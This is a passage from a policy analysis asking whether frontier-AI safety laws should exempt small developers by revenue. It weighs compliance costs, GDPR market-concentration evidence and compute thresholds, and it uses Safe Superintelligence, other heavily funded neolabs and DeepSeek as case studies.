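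Revenue is a poor choice for a law on catastrophic risk, since thieves could steal a capable model from a laboratory that has never sold anything. If the possible harm is L dollars and the full duties cut its yearly probability by d, they prevent dL dollars of expected harm a year. They are worth their cost if

dL > F.

The firm's output does not appear in this formula. Suppose the duties cost $3 million a year and the possible harm is $1 billion, the amount of property damage in the state definitions. The duties pay for themselves if they cut the yearly probability by more than 0.3 percentage points, whether the developer earns nothing or $10 billion. The required cut is smaller for worse catastrophes:

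| Possible harm | Cut in yearly probability that justifies $3 million a year | Cut that justifies $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.3 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| $10 billion | 0.03 points | 0.1 points |
| $100 billion | 0.003 points | 0.01 points |

0.3 percentage points is a large reduction in risk to expect from paperwork. If a laboratory's yearly risk of a $1 billion accident is 0.1%, no rule can reduce it by 0.3 points, and the duties would not be worth $3 million even at the largest company. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, so people will disagree about whether the duties are worthwhile. But someone who thinks they are worthwhile for a large developer should think the same for a small one with an equally dangerous model, unless the duties do less good there or cost more.

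They may do less good if the small developer has fewer users. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe has two parts: an amount a that comes with having the model at all, and an amount b for each user. With q users, the probability is a + bq, and if the duties remove a share e of it, they are worth their cost when

eL(a + bq) > F.

Suppose the duties cost $3 million a year and remove 30% of the risk of a $1 billion harm. They are worth their cost when the yearly risk is above 1%. If simply having the model creates a 1.2% risk, no developer should be exempt. If it creates a 0.4% risk, and every 10 million users add 0.1 percentage points, developers with fewer than 60 million users should be exempt. So a size test can make sense even for catastrophes, but only when the risk from simply having the model is below the break-even level. In this example, the test should count users, which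 revenue may not track.

The calculation also applies to each duty separately. Bradford gives the example of access rules for disabled people, under which a small building might need Braille signs but not an elevator. An anonymous reporting channel that costs a lab $50,000 a year needs to cut the probability of a $1 billion accident by only 0.005 percentage points to justify its cost. A $2 million audit would need to cut it by 0.2 percentage points. A lawmaker worried about cost could therefore excuse small developers from the audit and still require the channel. Small frontier developers already have some duties, so the relevant cost is what the higher tier would add.

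### Pierce's case against special treatment

The law professor Richard Pierce opposed lighter rules for small firms in a 1998 article, *Small is Not Beautiful*. As Bradford describes it, Pierce argued that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation tries to prevent. He conceded that exemptions explain part of this, since an exempt firm may lawfully do what a larger one may not, but thought the pattern would remain without them. Agencies also direct a disproportionate share of their enforcement effort at large firms. Pierce thought small firms should follow any rule whose benefits exceed its costs.

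Bradford replies that a rule that passes that test overall can still be improved by exempting the smallest firms. Even if small firms do more harm for their size, a very small one does little harm in total, so below some size the fixed cost of regulating a firm exceeds the benefit. He reaches the same conclusion under the opposite view, which he associates with Ralph Nader, that big companies do most of the damage. Both results depend on the benefit of regulation falling to zero as the firm gets smaller, so Bradford's reply to Pierce fails if a tiny laboratory can cause a $1 billion accident.

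Evidence from other fields partly supports Pierce. Kaplow cites research suggesting that American air quality worsened partly because production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited. In *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (Legal Planet, 2021), Dan Farber argues that small firms are harder to monitor and comply less. He suggests that four or five national dry-cleaning companies might pollute less than tens of thousands of small ones.

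But the record on workplace deaths fits Pierce's claim less well. Small workplaces are more dangerous, as the previous section noted, but not because small companies own them. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* reports that among workplaces with fewer than 100 workers, those belonging to the smallest firms had the lowest death rates. Legal Planet suggests this may be because owners who work on site have a personal interest in safety there. The founders of a small AI laboratory may also know more about its daily work than a huge company's directors do, though a catastrophe would mostly hurt people elsewhere.

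The argument about regulators' time also depends on the number of firms. Inspecting thousands of small workplaces is very expensive and harder to justify than inspecting large ones. Few developers have trained frontier models, so a regulator could plausibly read every safety framework. Audits are harder to require of everyone. If few auditors understand frontier models, requiring every developer to be audited at once will raise prices and lengthen the wait, and large companies can more easily pay to go first. That is a reason to phase in or delay audits for small developers, but not to excuse them from assessing their own risks.

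### Does regulation concentrate markets?

Full duties could make society worse off by keeping out competitors, even if they prevent more harm than they cost a small laboratory. Competition gives customers lower prices and better products, but a developer deciding whether to enter the market does not consider most of that benefit. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on regulating frontier AI, warned that powerful incumbents might shape the rules for their own benefit. A $3 million duty would be negligible for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and the company might welcome it if it kept a rival out.

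The nearest well-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018 and applies to small firms as well as large ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the leading vendors than the others, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

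Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data, and Facebook and Google gained relative to their rivals. But Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though they persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. A study that stopped after a few weeks would have greatly overstated the lasting overall effect.

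The effect on phone apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Using a model of the app market, it estimated that the law reduced total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

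The EU's data protection law seems to have discouraged apps that would have succeeded as well as weak ones. *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps fell by 47% and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. This is the strongest evidence that uniform duties can stop useful products from appearing.

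It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier AI. Many app developers have tiny budgets, so even a modest legal cost can exceed what an app earns. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many firms' businesses partly relied on, whereas a safety framework leaves a laboratory free to sell the same product. And in the vendor study, the market became more concentrated because websites dropped their smaller suppliers, not because those suppliers failed under their own compliance costs. These differences suggest that the full duties would discourage a smaller share of frontier laboratories than the GDPR did of apps. However, each loss would harm competition more, because there are far fewer frontier laboratories than apps.

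Pollution rules offer a second comparison. In a 1986 study that Bradford discusses, Brock and Evans did not find that pollution control costs fell much more heavily on small businesses. They thought this might be because so many small businesses were exempt, by law or in practice. Yet the average size of workplaces grew a lot in the industries with the strictest enforcement, which Bradford takes as a sign that larger businesses became more dominant there.

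### What the full duties might cost

The $3 million in these examples is an assumption, and no reliable data support it or any other figure. The California committee that added the revenue test gave no cost estimate for a start-up. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so any estimate of their cost is a forecast. The cost of following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, is also hard to estimate because it depends on how much testing a developer would have done anyway.

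Full duties might cost a laboratory roughly $1 million to $10 million a year. The low end would cover three specialists at $300,000 each and $100,000 of outside advice. The high end would cover 20 specialists at $400,000 each and a $2 million audit. The table compares this range with the budget for the example training run from the previous section and with three illustrative budgets.

| Budget | $1 million a year | $3 million a year | $10 million a year |
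|---|---|---|---|
| University research group with $5 million a year | 20% | 60% | 200% |
| One training run at $56 million | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| Pre-revenue lab that spends $500 million a year | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Company with $10 billion in revenue | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

These duties would crush the university group, but it could not afford the training run either, so it would pass the compute threshold only if somebody gave it the computing time. For a laboratory that can afford the run, $3 million is a noticeable expense but probably would not put it out of business. The laboratory's whole budget will be well above $56 million, so the duties would take less than 5.4% of it.

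Delays could cost a laboratory more than the paperwork does. A laboratory that spends $500 million a year spends about $42 million a month, so waiting one month for an auditor would cost more than four years of compliance at the top of the range. The three state laws do not require official approval before a release, which makes such delays less likely. Small laboratories would have a much stronger complaint against a law that did.

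The strength of the competition argument depends on how likely the full duties are to keep a new laboratory out of the market. Suppose the duties cost the laboratory $3 million a year and prevent $5 million in expected harm, for a net gain of $2 million, and the laboratory's presence in the market would be worth $500 million a year to customers. If the duties have a 1% chance of keeping it out, customers' expected loss is $5 million, which exceeds the net gain, so an exemption is better. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $500,000, and the full duties are better. The privacy studies suggest that the chance can be high for very small firms. It seems likely to be much lower for a laboratory that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, though nobody has measured it.

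### Will the compute threshold keep out small firms?

Critics of the revenue test answer the argument about cost by saying that no developer who can pay for a run of 10^26 operations is small. Toner and Fist made a similar point in favor of compute thresholds in general. When the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a threshold at that level exempts smaller developers, so a law needs no separate test of size.

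But computing power gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, drew on a forecast in which AI chips become about 1.65 times as efficient each year. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the $56 million run would cost about $12.5 million after three years and $4.6 million after five. Compliance at $3 million a year would rise from 5% of the run's cost to 24% and then 65%. Prices may fall more slowly if demand for chips stays high, but a fixed threshold will probably reach smaller firms eventually.

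Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would pass the thresholds. They expected the total computing power available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold each year, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the pattern they had found for 2017 to 2023. According to estimates from April 2025, two publicly available models were above 10^26 operations and about 30 were above 10^25, the European threshold. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 (90% interval: 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306).

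A steady rise from two to 81 models above 10^26 would bring the count to about 11 by the end of 2026. A much higher or lower count then would be an early sign that the forecast is off. The forecast could undercount the models subject to the rules, because its database includes only notable models and it covers only released ones, while the state laws also cover developers that keep their models in-house. It could also overcount them, because some of the models will come from developers that never offer them in the United States or Europe.

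The laws regulate developers, but the forecast counts models, so it does not show how many firms the revenue test would spare. If each developer released five of the 81 models, there would be only about 16 developers, most of them probably large. If the cheaper runs attracted many newcomers, there could be several dozen developers, and some would be small by any ordinary measure.

Falling prices strengthen the cost argument over time, but they do not show that a revenue threshold is the right remedy. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. It would spare a small firm that trains a cheap model far behind the leaders, while still covering a lab that has one of the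 best models but no revenue yet. Its weakness is that it could eventually exempt models that are still dangerous. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2029, when many more firms will be able to afford to train one.

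## Do revenue, headcount and valuation identify the labs that matter?

A firm-size exemption needs a measure of size. The three American laws use revenue, many older laws count employees, and people in the technology industry usually describe a start-up by its valuation, the price investors put on the whole company when they buy shares. For a law on catastrophic risk, the labs that matter are those with a model capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe. The compute test already leaves out large companies without such a model, so the main risk of a poor size measure is that it exempts a lab that has one.

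### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-known lab with a lot of money and no sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Hetzner, 2024). They planned to sell nothing until they had built their single product, a safe superintelligence (an AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks).

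Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had about 20 staff in March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence Inc*. Its first funding round, in September 2024, raised $1 billion. StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* reports that this round valued SSI at $5 billion, and that a $2 billion round in April 2025 raised the valuation to $32 billion. Google's owner, Alphabet, and the chip maker Nvidia also invested that spring, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025).

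On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a further investment in SSI and said that access to its newest chips would increase SSI's computing power "by an order of magnitude". Neither company disclosed the amount. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that day that it was $5 billion, citing a person briefed on the deal. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cited data from PitchBook, which tracks private companies, showing that SSI had raised more than $7 billion and was still valued at $32 billion. If the $5 billion figure is right, SSI's three rounds add up to $8 billion.

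Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had just over 50 employees in August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One of its investors said that month that its first model was about to appear, but no launch followed. The forecasting company FutureSearch then cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%. FutureSearch says in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* that SSI has released no model, product or paper since it began.

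SSI does not seem to have published a safety framework either. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with such frameworks. SSI was not among them, or among the companies that had promised a framework but not yet produced one. A copy of SSI's website from August 2025 contains only a short mission statement, in which the company says it will make sure its safety "always remains ahead" of its capabilities. A year later, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported that the site had long offered little beyond that statement and a way to apply for jobs.

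SSI may well have careful plans that it keeps private. Its small staff is not a good reason for the silence, since METR's list of twelve companies includes Magic, another young start-up. Approaching legal deadlines may better explain which labs publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had issued fuller frameworks as compliance dates in the United States and Europe approached, although it criticized some of them for lacking numerical thresholds or independent audits. A lab without revenue faces no such deadline under the American laws.

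### Is SSI a frontier developer at all?

It is not publicly known whether SSI has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If it has not, the compute test puts it outside all three state laws, and its lack of revenue makes no legal difference. SSI therefore shows what a revenue test could miss, but it is not a proven case of a frontier developer escaping the full duties.

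Before the Nvidia deal, SSI had raised $3 billion, enough to pay for more than 50 training runs of 10^26 operations at the $56 million per run estimated earlier, so money was not the obstacle. But SSI might not have wanted such a run. Nvidia describes its work as a new research direction, which could need less compute than the usual methods, and Sutskever said of the deal that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". His comment suggests that SSI's largest training runs were still to come.

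The deal makes it easier to cross the threshold. If the largest model SSI had trained by July 2026 took 2 × 10^25 operations, an equally long run on ten times the computing power would take 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts of computing power in 2028. That is enough for about 145,000 chips if each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about eight days.

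If SSI crosses the threshold, its duties will depend on its revenue. FutureSearch thinks SSI may build a model as good as the leaders' around April 2031 without showing the public anything first. This is one forecaster's guess about a very secretive company, but California would require neither a safety framework nor a transparency report from a lab that did this.

### Revenue

Revenue measures what customers have paid for, so it gives some indication of how many people use a developer's models and how easily the developer could afford a compliance department. A regulator can check it against accounts and tax returns.

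California's revenue test takes effect late, however, because it uses revenue from the prior calendar year, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. A lab that started selling in July 2027 and took in $80 million a month would earn $480 million by December, just under the threshold, so it would stay in the lower tier for all of 2028. It would earn $960 million in 2028 and become a large frontier developer in January 2029, 18 months after its first sale.

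Labs that sell nothing can stay below a revenue threshold indefinitely, and there are now many of them. Investors use the term "neolabs" for young companies, usually founded by researchers who left the big developers, that put research ahead of products. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs that had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. The venture firm Leonis Capital used a much broader definition. Its study, published in Chinese as 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), counted 119 neolabs that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, most of them without revenue. Many of these companies work on robots or scientific tools and may never train a model above 10^26 operations.

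The affiliate rule covers a lab with little revenue if its owner is rich, but probably not if it only has rich investors. Nvidia's new shares came to about 14% of SSI if the company was worth $32 billion before Nvidia put in $5 billion, and less if it was worth more. A minority shareholder can have influence, especially if it also supplies the chips, but a stake of that size would not normally give Nvidia the control that would make it an affiliate. Nvidia's sales therefore probably do not count towards SSI's revenue.

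### Would the revenue test have covered OpenAI and Anthropic?

A revenue test based on the previous calendar year would not have counted OpenAI or Anthropic as large when they released two well-known models. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model open to the public, in March 2023. Press reports put the company's 2022 revenue at about $28 million. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Its sales had reached an annual rate of about $100 million by the end of 2023, so its revenue for the full year was lower.

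These figures come from press reports and company statements, not audited accounts. But OpenAI's would have to be wrong by a factor of about 18 to change the result, and Anthropic's by a factor of at least five. Including affiliates would probably not have changed it either. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI by then, but the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled the company, and Amazon and Google held only minority stakes in Anthropic.

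OpenAI's sales grew so fast in 2023 that it would probably have become large in January 2024, more than nine months after GPT-4 came out. Anthropic would have taken longer. Its annualized revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, rose from about $100 million at the start of 2024 to about $1 billion at the end. If annualized revenue grows at a steady percentage rate from A to B over a year, the revenue actually earned in that year is

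(B − A) / ln(B / A).

For Anthropic, this gives $900 million divided by 2.3, or about $390 million, so by this estimate it would have stayed below the $500 million line until January 2026. Yet in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the new model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. By the same formula, a company growing tenfold a year has to be selling at a rate of about $1.3 billion a year by December for its revenue that year to reach $500 million.

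This exercise tests only the revenue threshold. The present laws also set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold, and Claude 3 Opus was probably below it too. Neither release would have made its developer a frontier developer under these laws, whatever the company earned.

An exemption would also have changed little about how these two companies behaved, since both published safety information by choice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first voluntary safety frameworks to September 2023, the month Anthropic issued its own. Anthropic's example counts against the claim that a company with less than $100 million in revenue can't write a framework, but it does not show that other labs with so little revenue would have written one without a legal duty.

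### Headcount

Headcount suits workplace laws, because each extra worker is another person at risk. It is also a rough measure of how heavily paperwork would burden a firm. Three compliance specialists, the low end of the earlier estimate for the full duties, would be 6% of a staff of 50 but 0.06% of a staff of 5,000.

But training a model relies mainly on chips, and a lab can buy a hundred times as many chips without hiring a hundred times as many people. SSI's $8 billion comes to about $160 million per employee. Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded in August 2026, soon raised $1.2 billion with a staff of 43, or $28 million per employee, according to Inc. Russia. The European Union's general definition of a small or medium-sized company includes a limit of 250 employees, which would exempt both labs if it were used as the test for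 AI developers.

Headcount may become even less informative as labs automate their own research. Inc. Russia reports that Discovery Loop's AI agents had already run more than 5,000 automated cycles of improving its models and infrastructure. Dean also claimed that his staff were, by some measures, at least ten times as productive as at their previous workplaces. These are a founder's claims about his own company, but if they are even partly right, a staff of 43 could do research that used to need several hundred people.

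A small staff is also a doubtful reason to lighten safety duties, since it may include no full-time security specialist.

Headcount is fairly easy to verify, since payroll records show how many people a company employs on a given day, and a law could require a check every quarter. But a lab could keep its headcount down by using contractors, or by buying data work and engineering from other firms. The larger problem is that regulators would learn very little about the lab's models even from an accurate, up-to-date count.

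### Valuation

Of the three measures, only valuation would identify SSI. Investors value a lab on its expected future, so its valuation can rise years before its first sale, and a high valuation usually means the lab can buy a lot of computing power. A $1 billion valuation threshold would have covered SSI from its first funding round in September 2024, provided it also passed the compute test.

Valuation is a difficult measure to use because it reflects expectations, which can change much faster than anything in the lab. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, announced a valuation of $5.1 billion with no product and no revenue. 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Forbes* article, reports that investors first put in $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million. Roughly a month later, they put in $1.1 billion at a pre-money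 valuation of $4 billion. In that time, the company would have moved from far below a $1 billion threshold to far above it.

Leonis Capital found that pricing a neolab often resembles an auction for researchers who are leaving the big companies. The price rises with the founders' reputations, the people who have agreed to join, and the investors willing to back them, and strong demand for shares in one round can justify a higher price in the next. Young drug companies also raise money for years before they sell anything, but their valuations respond to clinical trials, which follow a known sequence. Investors in a neolab get only occasional signs of whether its research is working.

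Some investors also have reasons to pay a high price that are unrelated to the lab's models. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) mentions the SSI investment while covering the worry that chip suppliers are financing their own customers. Globes thought SSI would probably repay Nvidia by buying its processors. An investor that expects to get much of its money back through sales can accept a higher share price. This matters less to a safety regulator than to other shareholders, because the lab still ends up with the chips.

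A lab's valuation is also hard to determine from outside. SSI reportedly raised $5 billion in July 2026 without publishing a new valuation, so the latest public figure was 15 months old. FutureSearch warns that business directories put SSI's total funding anywhere from $3 billion to $14.1 billion, and that one automatically generated page invented $1.2 million in revenue. A regulator could demand the documents from a share sale, but the price in them would date from the last sale. A lab funded by its parent company, as DeepSeek was for years in China, may never sell shares.

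If the valuation of a lab with a frontier model falls from $6 billion to $400 million, its model can do as much harm as before, and the lab may be cutting security staff to save money. A valuation test with a single threshold would release the lab from the full duties. A law could avoid this by keeping a developer under those duties for some years after it first qualifies. The same fix would work for a revenue test, except for companies that have never had revenue.

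### Five other heavily funded labs

SSI is unusually secretive, but several other labs have also raised large sums with few or no sales. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes its office as a couple dozen desks and some whiteboards. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that Flapping Airplanes was not yet selling anything. It also lists other companies that raised money before they had products, including AMI Labs, the start-up of Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta.

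Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in February 2025, is further along. It released a second-generation model in November 2026, according to ANI's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

| Lab | Staff | Money raised and valuation | Products, models and revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not given | $2 billion at $12 billion (July 2025) | Tinker, a service for customizing models; Inkling and Inkling 2 Small (November 2026); revenue not given | ANI; Singh |
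| Discovery Loop | 43 (autumn 2026) | $1.2 billion; valuation undisclosed | No commercial product announced (autumn 2026) | Inc. Russia |
| Flapping Airplanes | A couple dozen (October 2026) | $180 million in January 2026, then $1 billion at $6 billion in October | Nothing on sale (October 2026) | Rojas; Stanciuc; Ámbito |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Not given | $1.1 billion at $5.1 billion (by July 2026) | No product or revenue (July 2026) | 虎嗅网 |
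| AMI Labs | Not given | About $1 billion (March 2026) | No product (October 2026) | Ámbito |

At least four of the five labs would fall below a $500 million revenue threshold, and the fifth, Thinking Machines, may too. Each has raised enough to pay for many training runs of 10^26 operations, though that does not mean they have trained such a model or intend to. Flapping Airplanes, for example, wants to train AI with less data and compute. If its research succeeds, it could build a capable model while staying under the compute threshold.

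Thinking Machines, a lab valued at $12 billion, has released a new model, Inkling 2 Small, that almost certainly falls far below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Only 17 billion of its 594 billion parameters are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. At that rate, the model would have needed nearly a thousand trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and developers normally use tens of trillions. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but probably not enough to make up the difference. A valuation test alone would still have covered the lab, which is a good reason to keep the compute test alongside whatever measure of size is used.

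### The case for revenue

Revenue has advantages as a legal test. Companies already calculate it for tax and for their investors, and outside accountants often audit it. California can fine only large frontier developers, so a prosecutor must prove that the company was one. An audited figure is much easier to defend in court than an estimate of what a private company is worth or how dangerous its model might be. Revenue can still be disputed, since a developer that sells through a cloud company might record the customer's whole payment or only its own share, but this matters only for companies near the revenue threshold.

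The delay also gives companies time to prepare. A company whose sales pass $500 million in October knows that the full duties will begin in January, and can hire people and write its framework before then. If the threshold were based on valuation and the law gave no grace period, a company could be in breach on the day a funding round closed.

Revenue also tracks use, but only roughly. A company with $10 billion in sales almost certainly has more users, and so more chances of misuse, than one with $10 million. But a developer could earn $500 million from about two million people paying $20 a month, or from a few large contracts with other businesses. One that gives its chatbot away could have far more users and no revenue. Thinking Machines said it would let anyone download Inkling 2 Small once outside testing was complete, and people who run a downloaded model don't have to pay its developer.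 Lawmakers concerned with reach could use the number of users instead of revenue, though they would still have no way to count people who run their own copies.

Anthropic defended the exemption in a post introducing the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, praising the law for "exempting smaller companies from unnecessary regulatory burdens". That defense is reasonable for a company with modest sales and a model well behind the frontier, and revenue is an easy way to find such companies. It is much weaker for a company with billions of dollars from investors. SSI has raised enough money to pay $10 million a year, the top of the earlier estimate for the full duties, for 800 years.

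## What does DeepSeek show about exempting small developers?

Critics of firm-size exemptions often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with modest sales and very capable models. But its size has made no legal difference so far, because it trains its models with far fewer than 10^26 operations and so falls outside the three American laws anyway. If it crossed that threshold, it might well count as a large developer because of the revenue of a hedge fund with the same owner.

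### The company and its owner

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) describes it as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research and computing for three years, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026, including about 20 billion from Liang himself, and another 100 billion yuan by late October. The two rounds total roughly $22 billion.

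Liang has kept control of the company. He still owned 67.4% of it in November, when its implied valuation was $86 billion. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that most investors in the June round had to put their money into a partnership he manages and got no voting rights.

DeepSeek's sales are tiny by comparison. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* (2026) reports revenue of 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million, for the first seven months of 2026. That was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, which implies around $7 million for that year. Huxiu reports a net loss of 715 million yuan for the same seven months. Together, the revenue and loss imply costs of about $177 million for the period, or roughly $300 million a year.

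In July, The Information put DeepSeek's annualized revenue at between $400 million and $500 million, or $33 million to $42 million a month. The seven-month total averages only $10 million a month. Both figures can be right if sales jumped around the middle of the year, but they may count different things. Even at $40 million a month from August to December, DeepSeek's 2026 revenue would be about $270 million.

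The technical report for V4, the model family DeepSeek released in April 2026, lists nearly 300 authors by Huxiu's count, ten of whom had already left the company. An author list is only a rough guide to staff size, but DeepSeek is clearly much larger than Safe Superintelligence.

### What V3's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek became famous for the low training cost of V3, a model it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

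2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours, or less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 GPU hours teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on post-training, the stage that turns a model into a useful assistant.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. It leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and the experiments that led to the design, as well as the price of buying the chips, which would have been about $61 million at $30,000 each. It is therefore a mistake to compare the figure with another company's whole research budget, and legislators who want a spending trigger have to specify which of these costs count.

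V3 still took little compute to train on a fairer comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3. The paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

### How much compute did the models take?

The rule of six operations per active parameter for each training token gives an estimate for V3. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

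6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10^24 operations using its own formulas. The chip hours are also consistent with 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Spread over 2.788 million hours, that is about 330 trillion operations a second per chip, a believable working speed for an H800.

V4 Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, gives 33 trillion training tokens:

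6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

This estimate covers only pretraining and ignores some of the extra computation needed to process long documents. After pretraining, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train several specialist models, then trained the final model to imitate them. If the omitted work added just over 3%, V4 Pro passed 10^25 operations. It probably did, although post-training took only 0.2% of the chip hours for V3. To pass 10^26, the omitted work would have to exceed nine times the pretraining computation, which is very unlikely.

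DeepSeek's next model may have needed much less computation to train. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new base model, the version before post-training, performs about as well as V4 Pro's in DeepSeek's own tests. It uses 8 billion or 16 billion parameters at a time, compared with V4 Pro's 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as it did V4 Pro, training with 16 billion parameters would have taken about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, a third of V4 Pro's total.

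### Is DeepSeek outside the laws because it is small?

The table applies each test separately, as if the present laws had been in force when DeepSeek released the models.

| Test | V3 (December 2024) | V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union: more than 10^25 operations | No; about a third of the threshold | Borderline, but probably yes |
| American states: more than 10^26 operations | No; about 3% of the threshold | No; about 10% of the threshold |
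| More than $500 million revenue in the previous year, DeepSeek alone | Almost certainly not | No; about $7 million |
| The same, with High-Flyer's revenue added | Unclear | Probably yes |

Abolishing the revenue test would give DeepSeek no new duties, because it is below the American compute threshold. In Europe, V4 Pro's status depends on a difference of a few percent in compute, which outsiders can't measure.

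Reports differ on who owns DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026* (2026) says that High-Flyer does, while The Edge Singapore says that Liang holds a majority of both companies. Either arrangement would make High-Flyer an affiliate under the state laws.

Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund company, told The Edge Singapore that High-Flyer could have earned more than $700 million in 2025, assuming a 1% management fee and a 20% performance fee. Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* puts the fund's return that year at 57%. At that return, the fees come to 12.4% of the money under management, so Li's estimate implies about $5.6 billion in the funds. The true fees may be lower, because High-Flyer stopped taking outside money some years ago and may not charge its own people the usual rates.

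Most of this revenue would disappear in a bad year. If the same funds made no gain, they would pay High-Flyer only the 1% fee, about $56 million. High-Flyer would need a return of about 39% to earn $500 million by itself. DeepSeek could therefore move in and out of the full duties depending on High-Flyer's trading results, even if its models didn't change.

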